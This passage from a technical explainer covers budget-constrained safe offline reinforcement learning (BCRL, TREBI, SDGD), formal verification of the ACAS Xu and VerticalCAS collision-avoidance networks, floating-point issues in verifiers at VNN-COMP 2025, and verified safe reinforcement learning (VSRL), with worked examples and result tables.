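| Average | 10 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 10 |

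A starting budget of 14 would leave 4 units to spare, and the new budgets would be 4 and 24. BCRL sets the budget for the first state of an episode in the same way. If half of all episodes start where the least cost is 0 and half where it is 8, an overall budget of 10 becomes 6 for the easy starts and 14 for the hard ones.

The update limits expected cost but lets unlucky episodes exceed the initial budget. In the example, half of the episodes cost 20, twice that budget. If an eleventh unit of cost would destroy the machine, the operator needs a guarantee that no episode costs more than 10.

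### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem applies to every policy that takes only allowed actions and updates the budget with BCRL's rule. It assumes that the original budget is at least the lowest achievable cost, averaged over the starting states. After every step, the new budget is then enough to cover the lowest achievable future cost, so an allowed action always exists. From any state with a sufficient budget $\delta$, the expected discounted cost is at most $\delta$. Averaged over the starting states, it is at most the original budget.

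The proof works because the cost of a step plus the average discounted new budget equals the old budget:

$$c+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\delta']=c+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_C^*(s')]+\delta-Q_C^*(s,a)=\delta .$$

The last step uses the definition of $Q_C^*(s,a)$ as the immediate cost plus the discounted average of the least future cost. Repeating the argument for longer and longer episodes gives the bound. Of the four claims about a budget, this is the one that bounds expected cost.

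The discount also weakens what the theorem implies about total cost. With $\gamma=0.99$, the value used in the experiments, a unit of cost 100 steps ahead counts as 0.37. If a robot incurs no cost for 161 steps and then 1 unit at each of the remaining 839 steps of a 1,000-step episode, its discounted cost is 19.8, within a budget of 20, but its total cost is 839.

When chance is involved, the rule can also exclude policies that satisfy the constraint. Suppose one action has a minimum future cost of 0 and another has 20. A policy that chooses each action half the time has an expected cost of 10, which satisfies a budget of 10, but BCRL forbids the second action under that budget.

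Brahmanage and Kumar suggest giving each kind of harm its own budget and allowing only actions that satisfy every budget. With several budgets, the guarantee that an allowed action exists may not hold. Suppose turning left risks 10 units of damage to vases and none to walls, while turning right risks the reverse. If each budget is 5, turning right satisfies the vase budget and turning left satisfies the wall budget, but neither action satisfies both.

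### From exact values to learned ones

Brahmanage and Kumar first tested BCRL on a small grid where an agent tries to reach a goal, but its moves sometimes go in the wrong direction. They knew all the probabilities, so the program could compute the least costs and block forbidden actions directly. BCRL met the cost limit in every case where a solution existed, and its reward was slightly below the best possible policy's. The gap closed as the moves became more reliable.

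The version for robots departs from the theorem in three ways. First, neural networks estimate the least costs from recorded data. Like FISOR, BCRL gives extra weight to low estimates, and an estimate that is too low allows actions the budget cannot cover. Brahmanage and Kumar tested the effect by stopping the cost network's training early, and they describe it as minor. Stopping after 20% of the training raised the cost by 11% to 54% on four of six tasks. But on the other two, in which a car follows a circle, it raised the cost from about 0.5 times the budget to 2.79 and 2.49 times.

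Second, nothing blocks a forbidden action while the robot is running. During training, the program pairs each recorded action with random budgets no smaller than its estimated least cost. An action with an estimated least cost of 8 never appears with a budget of 5, so the network, which learns by imitation, is unlikely to choose it at that budget. Brahmanage and Kumar found no need for an extra penalty, but the theorem assumes that the network never chooses a forbidden action.

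Third, the program uses the theorem's budget update only in training and a different one at run time. At each step, the run-time rule subtracts the cost observed so far from the original budget, spreads the remainder evenly over the remaining steps, and converts it to a discounted value. For a budget of 20 and an episode of 1,000 steps, the first input to the network is about 2. If the robot reaches step 500 without any cost, the input rises to about 4. In the example with the lucky and unlucky states, this rule would again give both states the same budget, the problem BCRL's update was meant to solve.

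The policy's cost also depends on a training setting, the weight given to low cost estimates. On a task in which a ball runs along a corridor, changing this weight by one step raised the cost from 0.07 to 3.09 times the budget. On six of the eight tasks tested, lowering the weight steadily reduced the cost. An operator with a simulator can find a suitable weight by trial and error, but a shipping company with only old voyage records would have to choose one without testing it.

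### Results on 38 tasks

Brahmanage and Kumar tested BCRL on all 38 DSRL tasks, with three budgets and three random seeds. They compared it with CDT and three other methods that accept a new budget without retraining. CAPS learns several policies and switches between them as the budget runs down. LSPC, from *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, first learns a cautious policy and then searches similar actions for higher reward. CCAC adds the remaining budget to a similar model. Each cell gives reward, then normalised cost.

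| Method | Safety-Gymnasium, 21 tasks | BulletSafetyGym, 8 tasks | MetaDrive, 9 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 |
| CAPS | 0.36 / 0.76 | 0.57 / 0.86 | 0.38 / 0.54 |
| CCAC | 0.41 / 3.18 | 0.54 / 1.07 | −0.06 / 0.07 |
| LSPC | 0.34 / 1.10 | 0.60 / 1.01 | 0.74 / 1.24 |
| BCRL | 0.38 / 0.57 | 0.58 / 0.67 | 0.69 / 0.81 |

BCRL was the only method in this comparison whose average cost was below the budget on every task. Among methods within budget on average, it also earned the most reward in each simulator, though it beat CAPS by only 0.02 and 0.01 in the first two. B2R was not in the comparison. Its reported average rewards were higher in all three simulators, but it exceeded its budget on three tasks and normally needs a new network for each budget.

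BCRL's costs vary widely around their averages, with standard deviations of 0.68, 0.46 and 0.27 in the three simulators. On the Point robot's first button-pressing task, the average cost is 0.79 with a standard deviation of 2.10. If all the results behind an average were within budget, between 0 and 1, their standard deviation could not be much above 0.5. The standard deviation is at least 0.58 on all twelve Goal, Push and Button tasks, so some results on each task were over budget.

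On the level 2 Goal tasks, where hitting a vase adds to the cost, BCRL's costs were 0.77 for Point and 0.47 for Car. Its rewards were 0.38 and 0.19, close to B2R's and well below those of RCDT, which exceeded its budget. On the two Button tasks for Car, BCRL stayed within budget, but its rewards were −0.06 and −0.20. A negative reward here means that the return was lower than that of the worst episode in the data.

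These results give little evidence that the update for chance is responsible for BCRL's safety. Brahmanage and Kumar used that update in training for Safety-Gymnasium and BulletSafetyGym and used subtraction for MetaDrive, but they also report results with the other method for each simulator. Both versions had an average cost below the budget on all 38 tasks. Compared with subtraction, the update for chance lowered the average cost from 0.65 to 0.57 in Safety-Gymnasium and from 0.72 to 0.67 in BulletSafetyGym. In MetaDrive, it lowered the cost from 0.81 to 0.52 but also lowered the reward from 0.69 to 0.48.

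The ranking also depends on when training stops. The main comparison uses the final network from each method. In a second comparison, Brahmanage and Kumar trained LSPC and BCRL for longer, tested them repeatedly in the simulator, and kept the best network from each. On MetaDrive, LSPC then averaged a reward of 0.72 at a cost of 0.40, better on both counts than BCRL's 0.69 and 0.81. This selection requires a simulator, which an offline method is meant to work without.

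The paper's appendix defines normalised cost using the lowest and highest recorded costs instead of the budget. If its tables used that formula, a value below 1 would not mean that a policy stayed within budget. But the scores for CDT match those in earlier papers that divide by the budget, so the appendix formula is probably a mistake.

### Ships in the Singapore Strait

Brahmanage and Kumar also tested BCRL on a task that uses real shipping data. About two years of position reports from tankers and cargo ships in the Singapore Strait yielded about 125,000 voyages, with one record every ten seconds. The simulated ship earns a reward of 100 for coming within 200 metres of its destination and incurs a cost of 1 at each step in which it is within 555 metres of another vessel. Experts regard that distance as a close-quarters situation, though a collision is not necessarily imminent.

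The researchers selected the most crowded fifth of the scenarios and ran 100 episodes for each of three random seeds. The captains' figures come from the original voyages.

| Controller | Steps in close quarters | Voyages completed | Average distance from the captain's route | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captains | 30% | 100% | 0 m | 4.4 m/s |
| BCRL | 26% | 88% | 52 m | 3.7 m/s |
| CAPS | 23% | 73% | 87 m | 5.7 m/s |
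| LSPC | 17% | 23% | 252 m | 8.5 m/s |
| CCAC | 11% | 0% | 371 m | 21.4 m/s |

BCRL spent slightly less time in close quarters than the captains. The other learned policies avoided close quarters more often than BCRL but completed fewer voyages. CCAC never arrived and averaged about 42 knots, a speed no tanker can reach. BCRL's improvement over the captains is modest, since its result varied by about 3 percentage points and it missed the destination in 12% of episodes.

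The other vessels replay their recorded paths and do not react to the simulated ship. A real captain might turn away from an approaching tanker, or turn in an unexpected direction. The results also give the share of steps spent in close quarters rather than a cost measured against a budget, so they show a useful balance between caution and progress but not whether the ship stayed within a limit.

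### Budgets that change while the system runs

An operator may need to change the budget during an episode, for example when a delivery robot enters a crowded building. BCRL can accept a new budget at any step because training pairs each recorded action with many budgets. But if the least future cost from the robot's current state, $V_C^*(s)$, is 8 and the operator cuts the budget from 20 to 5, no action can satisfy it. The operator could at least use BCRL's estimate of $V_C^*(s)$ to detect this, whereas CDT provides no such estimate.

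TREBI (Trajectory-based REal-time Budget Inference), which Lin and colleagues published in 2023 at about the same time as CDT, applies the budget during planning instead of training. Their example is an advertising system in which each advertiser sets a different budget and there is no time to train a new policy for each one.

TREBI trains a diffusion model on whole recorded trajectories, without regard to any budget. When the system runs, the model starts with noise and turns it into a plan, and a guidance term pushes each intermediate version towards higher reward and a cost within the current budget. Generating the whole plan at once avoids the errors that build up when a model predicts one step at a time. In theory, the best plans follow the distribution

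$$q_b^*(\tau)=\begin{cases}p(\tau)\,e^{\alpha R(\tau)}/Z & \text{if } C(\tau)\le b,\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $p(\tau)$ is how often trajectory $\tau$ occurs in the records, $b$ is the budget, $\alpha$ sets the preference for reward, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The table applies the formula to the four recorded episodes from the discussion of CDT, all equally common, with $\alpha$ held at 0.05 for simplicity.

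| Episode | Cost | Return | Budget 5 | Budget 10 | Budget 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 40 | 100% | 12% | 5% |
| B | 6 | 70 | 0% | 55% | 22% |
| C | 10 | 60 | 0% | 33% | 13% |
| D | 25 | 90 | 0% | 0% | 60% |

Changing the budget only changes which trajectories the formula removes, so the diffusion model does not need retraining. Like B2R, TREBI accepts any cost within the budget, but it excludes plans that exceed the budget after training, whereas B2R removes episodes that exceed it before training.

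Lin and colleagues note that planning with whole trajectories is exactly equivalent to choosing a policy only when the same action always has the same result. When outcomes vary by chance, the formula can select plans that depend on luck. In the example with the lucky and unlucky states, a budget of 10 removes every trajectory through the unlucky state, because each costs at least 20, and leaves only plans that pass through the lucky one. The formula permits this as long as the plans stay close enough to the records, and discarding half of the recorded outcomes falls within typical limits. The plan then satisfies the budget with certainty, but the robot still ends up in the unlucky state half the time.

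Lin and colleagues report that TREBI handled changing budgets more effectively than earlier offline methods, both in simulation and in a large advertising system. The advertising test shows that the approach works outside a robot simulator, although exceeding the budget there costs money and does not injure anyone.

*Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses a weakness of guided planning. If one term pushes a plan towards higher reward and another pushes it towards lower cost, the two can conflict, and the plan may end up over budget. The paper's method, SDGD (Safe Decoupled Guidance Diffusion), uses the budget to determine the region in which the model generates plans and reward to guide the choice within that region.

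SDGD applies the budget through classifier-free guidance, a standard technique in image generation. The diffusion model predicts each correction to the plan twice, once with the budget as an input and once without, and the program amplifies the difference. If the model would move a point on the path by 2 centimetres without the budget and by 3 centimetres with it, a guidance weight of 1.5 moves the point by 3.5 centimetres. An operator can change the budget between or during episodes by changing the input.

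The reward term can still pull a plan towards high-cost trajectories, since fast and dangerous routes often have higher rewards. SDGD therefore relabels the reward targets in the training data so that they no longer favour those routes. The paper's analysis shows that relabelling reduces the extra cost caused by reward guidance if the direction of the guidance meets a certain condition. This analysis is a first-order approximation, which describes the effect of small adjustments to a plan, so it supports expecting lower costs but does not bound the cost of a completed episode.

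## ACAS Xu: proving properties of a collision-avoidance network

The evidence that CDT, BCRL and the other learned policies stay within a budget comes from test episodes. Because a trained neural network is a fixed mathematical function, formal verification can prove that no input in a given range produces a forbidden output, even though nobody could test every input in that range.

ACAS Xu provided an early demonstration of formal verification on neural networks with a practical purpose. It is a collision-avoidance system that advises an unmanned aircraft whether to turn away from another aircraft, called the intruder. The system was designed around a table of more than 2 gigabytes that lists advice for different situations. That size is a concern for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained neural networks to approximate the table in less than 3 megabytes.

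### Forty-five small networks

The advisory depends on seven quantities: the distance to the intruder $\rho$, the angle to the intruder $\theta$, the intruder's relative heading $\psi$, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs.

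Each network scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. Each network has six layers between its inputs and outputs, with a total of 300 units called ReLUs. Each unit computes a weighted sum. If the sum is positive, the unit is active and outputs the sum. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0.

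Earlier certification work tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argue that this is not enough for the networks, because a faulty output could lie between the tested inputs. They wrote ten properties to check instead. The third requires that a network never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching:

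$$\begin{gathered}1500\le\rho\le1800,\quad -0.06\le\theta\le0.06,\quad \psi\ge3.10,\quad v_{\text{own}}\ge980,\quad v_{\text{int}}\ge960\\ \Longrightarrow\quad y_{\text{clear}}>\min_{i\neq\text{clear}}y_i .\end{gathered}$$

Distances are in feet, speeds in feet per second and angles in radians, and $y_i$ is the score for advisory $i$. A heading $\psi$ close to $\pi$ means the aircraft are flying in opposite directions.

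### Searching for a counterexample

Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, searches for an input that meets the property's conditions but violates its requirement. If it finds one, the property fails and the input is a counterexample. If it proves that no such input exists, the property holds.

Fixing every unit's state as active or inactive reduces the network to linear equations. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, can then determine whether a counterexample exists. But $n$ units have $2^n$ combinations of states, or about $2\times10^{90}$ for 300 units.

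A tiny network shows how the search works. It has one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and two units, which output $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,-x)$. The network adds these outputs, and the search must determine whether the sum can reach 1.5.

| First unit | Second unit | Possible inputs | Highest output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Inactive | Active | −1 to 0 | 1 |
| Active | Active | 0 only | 0 |
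| Inactive | Inactive | 0 only | 0 |

No case reaches 1.5, so four checks cover infinitely many inputs. Reluplex can use fewer checks. If the first unit is active, $x$ cannot be negative, so the second unit cannot output more than 0. A single split on whether the first unit is active therefore determines the state of both units.

Reluplex also postpones splitting. It starts with provisional values that may break the ReLU rule, such as a unit with an input of 0 and an output of 0.5, and repairs them one at a time. It splits on a unit only after five attempts to repair it. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10% of the units often settled the rest.

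The worst case is still exponential, as the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes. Katz and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete by showing that a ReLU network can encode 3-SAT, a standard class of logic puzzles for which no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

A verifier is sound if its answers are always correct, and complete if it can always reach an answer given enough time. Katz and colleagues prove that the Reluplex algorithm is both. Other verifiers give up completeness to run faster. In the tiny network, each unit outputs between 0 and 1, so a verifier that considers the units separately can conclude only that their sum is at most 2. Such a verifier is sound, but it cannot rule out a sum of 1.5. Splitting the input range at 0 lowers the bound to 1, because in each half one of the units always outputs 0.

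### What Reluplex proved

The table gives the results for all ten properties. The hours are totals across the networks tested and exclude queries that timed out.

| Property | Proved | Failed | Timed out | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: "clear" scores at most 1,500 | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
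| 4. Intruder ahead, flying away more slowly: never "clear" | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
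| 10. Intruder far away, another network: "clear" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Of the 171 combinations of property and network, Reluplex proved 130, found counterexamples to 36 and left 5 undecided. The completed queries took about ten days of computing.

Property 2 was too strict. It failed on 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour was acceptable. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advice, so "clear" can get the worst score after a turn advisory even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to property 8, however, revealed a real fault, an input for which the network's output differed from the original table. Simulations had already shown signs of this discrepancy, and the network needed retraining.

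Verification time also depends on how many inputs a property covers. In a separate test, Katz and colleagues checked whether small changes to an input could alter the network's advice. For one input, Reluplex took 6 seconds to rule this out when each value could change by up to 0.01, but four hours when each could change by up to 0.1.

### From the network to the flight

Property 3 holds on all 42 networks tested, but it does not guarantee that the aircraft will miss each other. Under its conditions, the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so if they were at the same altitude, they would collide in less than a second. An immediate strong turn would move an aircraft only about 22 feet sideways in that time. Avoiding the collision depends on earlier advice, which the property does not cover.

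The closed loop consists of the network, the aircraft's response and the intruder's movements. Katz and colleagues leave a proof about this loop to future work. One approach is to check that no reachable set contains a collision. But if the model allows a range of accelerations, the analysis reports the system as unsafe if even one combination of them leads to a collision, however improbable that combination is.

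Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, calculate a limit on the probability instead. (Sydney Katz led this work, and Guy Katz led the work on Reluplex.) They use networks from VerticalCAS, an open-source system loosely modelled on the ACAS X family, to which ACAS Xu belongs. VerticalCAS advises aircraft to climb or descend rather than turn. It has one network for each previous advisory, and each network has four inputs, 125 units and nine possible advisories.

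### Bounding the probability of a near miss

The event to avoid is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The calculation has two stages.

In the first stage, the program divides the possible inputs into boxes, called cells, and a verifier finds every advisory the network could give in each cell. If there is more than one, the program splits the cell and checks again, down to a minimum size. Before calling the verifier, the program checks the cell's corners. If they produce different advisories, it can split the cell without calling the verifier. This stage took about 11 minutes for the full system, compared with an estimated four and a half hours for a uniform grid.

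The second stage adds a model of how the aircraft move each second. The intruder accelerates up, accelerates down or keeps its vertical speed, with equal probability. The aircraft with the system responds to advice one second late, and it accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time unless the advice is "clear of conflict".

Cells that overlap the near-collision region get a probability of 1. For every other cell $c$, the program calculates

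$$P(c)=\max_{a\in A_c}\ \sum_i p_i\ \max_{c'\in N_i(c,a)}P(c').$$

Here $A_c$ is the set of advisories possible in the cell, $p_i$ is the probability of movement $i$, and $N_i(c,a)$ contains every cell the aircraft could then reach. The formula takes the worst advisory and, for each movement, the worst next cell. Suppose that a cell has two possible advisories and each leads to two movements:

| Advisory | Worst next cell after the likely movement (80%) | Worst next cell after the unlikely movement (20%) | Bound |
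|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.064 |
| Do not descend | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.046 |

The cell's bound is 0.064 even if the network advises a climb in only a small corner of it. Under the motion model, the true probability cannot be higher. But the overestimate grows as the calculation repeats over 40 seconds of flight, and large cells can make the result useless. The program therefore also splits cells whose possible next cells have very different probabilities.

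Sydney Katz and colleagues tested the effect on a simplified problem in which the intruder starts each step descending at 90 feet per second. The table gives the highest bound for any state 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

| Splitting | Cells | Time | Highest bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| By advice only | 340,000 | 3 minutes | 100% |
| Also by next cell, coarse | 2.3 million | 9 minutes | 37.2% |
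| Also by next cell, fine | 8.9 million | 26 minutes | 3.05% |
| All methods | 12 million | 106 minutes | 2.68% |

For the full problem, the calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores and gave a highest bound of 6.05%. In the worst case, both aircraft are descending fast and the intruder is about 660 feet below. When both start in level flight, the bound is 4.73%. Sydney Katz and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations from various starting points. The simulated rates were lower than the bounds but followed the same pattern.

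This bound covers a whole encounter, but it allows about six near mid-air collisions in every hundred encounters that start in the worst cell. Part of that figure is overestimation, which more computation could probably reduce.

The result also depends on the motion model, which draws each second's error independently. A pilot who misunderstands an instruction might keep accelerating the wrong way for ten seconds. If the advice stays the same, the model gives this a probability of $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million. If real pilots make such mistakes more often, the true risk could exceed the bound.

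The number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method suits controllers that take a few physical measurements rather than camera images.

### When the verifier rounds its numbers

The proof that Reluplex is sound assumes exact arithmetic, but the program uses floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits. Guy Katz and colleagues chose them because exact calculations usually take at least ten times as long. Their program measures the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps of a certain kind and recalculates its equations if the error exceeds one millionth. They acknowledge that these checks increase confidence in the results but do not guarantee soundness.

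Rounding can also make a result depend on the order of the calculation. In arithmetic with three significant digits, $1000+4$ rounds to 1,000, so $(1000+4)-1000$ is 0, while $(1000-1000)+4$ is 4. If a property requires this sum to stay below 2, a verifier that uses the first order will certify a network that fails on a computer that uses the second. Real computers keep more digits, so the errors are much smaller. They matter mainly when a property holds by a tiny margin or when someone designs a network to exploit them.

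The annual VNN-COMP competition for neural network verifiers ran into this problem in 2025. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that some counterexamples broke a property on one machine but not on another, so they scored the tools twice. Strict scoring accepted a counterexample only if it broke the property on the organisers' machine, and tolerant scoring also accepted one that missed by up to one millionth.

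| Tool | Wrong or unsupported answers, strict | With tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |

In each additional error, a tool claimed that a property holds. SobolBox uses sampling and does not offer proofs, so its errors are less surprising. NeuralSAT, PyRAT, CORA and NNV made the other 51 errors. These properties may still hold in exact arithmetic, but by margins too small to rely on when the hardware changes.

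There are several ways to reduce the risk:

- **Safe rounding.** A verifier can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the calculated range always contains the exact one. PyRAT's developers say that it maintains soundness under floating-point arithmetic.
- **Checkable proofs.** A verifier can write out its proof for a separate program to check, as Guy Katz and colleagues proposed in 2017. Kaulen and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition.
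- **A safety margin.** An engineer can require the correct advisory to win by more than the largest possible rounding error. This also covers differences between the verifier's computer and the aircraft's, provided that the engineer has a reliable limit on the error.

Verifiers can also contain ordinary programming mistakes. SoundnessBench, one of the competition's problem sets, contains only false properties whose counterexamples are hard to find, so a verifier that reports a proof of one probably has a bug.

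### What current verifiers can handle

Seven tools completed the 2025 competition, which had 25 sets of problems. Each correct answer earned 10 points and each wrong one lost 150, so one mistake cancelled out 15 correct answers. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses a graphics processor to calculate bounds and splits a problem when the bounds are too loose. In the main track, it proved 1,493 properties and found 1,082 counterexamples without a recorded error.

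The 45 ACAS Xu networks are still part of the competition. Tools had 116 seconds for each of 186 combinations of property and network. The original checks took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. Time limits on other problems ranged from 20 seconds for a small text classifier to 480 seconds for traffic-sign recognition.

The networks varied greatly in size:

| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs | What the tools had to check |
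|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Advice over ranges of flight conditions |
| Cersyve | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | Safety of a control system throughout a bounded state space |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Whether small changes to an image alter its label |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,000 | The same, for changes to between one pixel and all of them |

Tool developers and other researchers proposed networks of these sizes as problems, and the tools could not necessarily solve every one. A proof for VGGNet16, the largest network, covers only slight variations of one picture, while a proof for Cersyve, whose networks are the smallest, covers every state in the allowed range and shows that the system never leaves a safe set. The Cersyve networks include the controller and a model of the system's motion, so the proof applies to the closed loop, but these networks have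 at most a few thousand parameters.

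## Verified safe reinforcement learning: proving a controller safe over many steps

Guy Katz and colleagues verified the ACAS Xu networks after training, one decision at a time. When a check like that fails, the designers have to train another network, which may also fail. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) run the verifier during training instead. Their method, VSRL (verified safe reinforcement learning), trains a controller to earn reward and adjusts it until the verifier can prove that it stays safe for a fixed number of steps.

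### What the proof claims

The designer divides the possible states into safe and unsafe ones, then chooses a set of starting states $S_0$ and a number of steps $K$. VSRL tries to prove that

$$s_t\in S_{\text{safe}}\ \text{ for every } s_0\in S_0 \text{ and every } t\le K,\qquad\text{where } s_{t+1}=F(s_t,\pi(s_t)).$$

This claim covers every trajectory, but only for $K$ steps. For the rest of the episode, Wu and colleagues use an ordinary limit on expected cost, which they set to zero and check by testing.

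The function $F$ is a small ReLU network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. For a drone that moves in two dimensions, it has two layers of six units each. Because the controller is also a network, ten steps of flight amount to one deep network containing ten copies of the controller and ten of $F$. The verifier α,β-CROWN can then bound the drone's position after ten steps as it would any other network's output. The proof assumes that $F$ describes the motion exactly, with no randomness.

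### One step by hand

Suppose a cart starts anywhere between positions 0 and 1 on a track and must not go past 1.2. At position $x$, the controller outputs $u=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$, and the model gives the next position as $x'=x+0.5u$.

Plain interval arithmetic bounds each quantity separately. Since $2x-1$ lies between −1 and 1, the ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, and so does the controller. Adding the extremes puts the next position between 0 and 1.5, which is too loose to prove that the cart stays within a limit of 1.2. The cart can't actually reach 1.5, because $x$ and $u$ would both have to be 1, and the controller outputs 0 when $x=1$.

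Splitting the starting positions at 0.5 gives a tighter bound. Below 0.5, the ReLU is inactive and $u=1$, so the cart moves to a position between 0.5 and 1. Above 0.5, $u=2-2x$, and the next position is $x+0.5(2-2x)=1$ wherever the cart started. The true range is therefore 0.5 to 1, within the limit. The split helps only if the verifier keeps the formula that links $u$ to $x$. If it records only that $u$ is between 0 and 1, the upper bound for starting positions above 0.5 is still 1.5.

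CROWN, the bounding method in α,β-CROWN, can keep this link without a split. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. For an input $z$ between −1 and 1, one valid pair is

$$z\ \le\ \mathrm{ReLU}(z)\ \le\ \tfrac12(z+1).$$

With $z=2x-1$, this puts $u$ between $1-x$ and $2-2x$, and the next position between $0.5+0.5x$ and 1, which again gives a range of 0.5 to 1. The lower line can have any slope from 0 to 1, and a slope of 0 would bring back the bound of 1.5. α,β-CROWN therefore searches for slopes that give tight bounds before splitting.

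### Why bounds loosen, and what training can do

Over several steps, the plain intervals get worse even though the cart settles down:

| Step | True range | Plain intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1.5 |
| 2 | exactly 1 | −0.5 to 2 |
| 3 | exactly 1 | −1.5 to 2.5 |

The calculation at each step starts from every position the previous bound allows, including ones the cart can never reach. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) calls this the wrapping effect and reports that errors compound rapidly when a verifier combines bounds on a network with bounds on the system it controls. Linear bounds reduce the problem but do not remove it.

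A different controller can be easier to verify. If the cart's controller outputs 30% as much, $u=0.3\,(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1))$, plain intervals bound the next position between 0 and 1.15, which proves that the cart stays within the limit. The highest position the cart can actually reach is 1 with either controller, so the weaker one is no safer in this respect. It is also slower, since one step from 0 takes the cart to 0.15 rather than 0.5.

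VSRL steers training towards controllers with tight bounds by penalizing any bound that overlaps an unsafe region. For an unsafe interval from $a$ to $b$ and computed bounds from $l$ to $h$, the penalty is

$$\max(h-a,0)\cdot\max(b-l,0).$$

If the unsafe interval runs from 1.2 to 2, the original controller's bounds of 0 to 1.5 give a penalty of $0.3\times2=0.6$, and the weaker controller's penalty is zero. CROWN's bounds are differentiable, so the training program can calculate how a small change to each controller weight would affect the penalty. The program adds the penalty to the usual loss for reward and cost.

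### The curriculum

Training for all $K$ steps at once would begin with bounds too loose to be useful. Wu and colleagues instead lengthen the horizon one step at a time:

1. They start with a controller from an ordinary safe reinforcement learning method and divide the starting states into cells.
2. In phase $k$, the verifier bounds the state after $k$ steps from each cell. Training concentrates on the cells whose bounds overlap an unsafe region, until none remain or the attempts run out.
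3. The program stores every cell whose bounds come close to an unsafe region, together with the step number. Later phases keep training on these cells so that progress at step 30 does not undo safety at step 12.

The number of cells can grow quickly. Halving every dimension twice gives 64 cells for a system with three state variables, but about 17 million for one with twelve. The program therefore splits first along the variables that appear in the safety rules, such as position and angle, and then along those that reduce the penalty fastest.

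Long horizons also use a lot of memory, because the program must trace the effect of each weight through every copy of the networks. Wu and colleagues cut the horizon into segments and use the box of possible states at the end of one segment as the start of the next. This discards the relationships between variables at each join, which loosens the bounds, but training then tightens them. For the two-dimensional drone, 20 rounds of training on one cell with a 20-step horizon took 19.6 seconds with segments and 152.1 seconds without them, on a desktop computer with one consumer graphics card. Wu and colleagues do not report the time for a full training run, which also depends on the number of cells and phases.

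### Different controllers for different starts

The curriculum can end with some cells still not proved safe. VSRL groups these cells by the rule their bounds break, such as a possible collision with a particular obstacle, and further trains a copy of the controller for each group. It repeats this until every starting cell has a controller proved safe for it. At the start of an episode, the system looks up its cell and uses the matching controller.

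With a single controller, Wu and colleagues verified 97.6% of the starting cells for the two-dimensional drone with fixed obstacles, but only 74.7% for a three-dimensional drone. Using several controllers raised both figures to 100%. However, the proof then depends on the drone looking up the right controller for its cell, which a faulty position sensor could prevent.

### Horizons and rewards

Wu and colleagues compared VSRL with five safe reinforcement learning methods, none of which trains for verification. A horizon counts as proved only if the verifier succeeds for every starting state. The best baseline may differ between columns.

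| Task | State variables | Steps proved, VSRL | Steps proved, best baseline | Reward, VSRL | Reward, best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 | 214 | 383 |
| Vehicle, moving obstacles | 4 | 50 | 13 | 401 | 393 |
| 2D drone, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 | 401 | 411 |
| 2D drone, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 | 364 | 374 |
| 3D drone, fixed obstacles | 12 | 15 | 4 | 122 | 145 |

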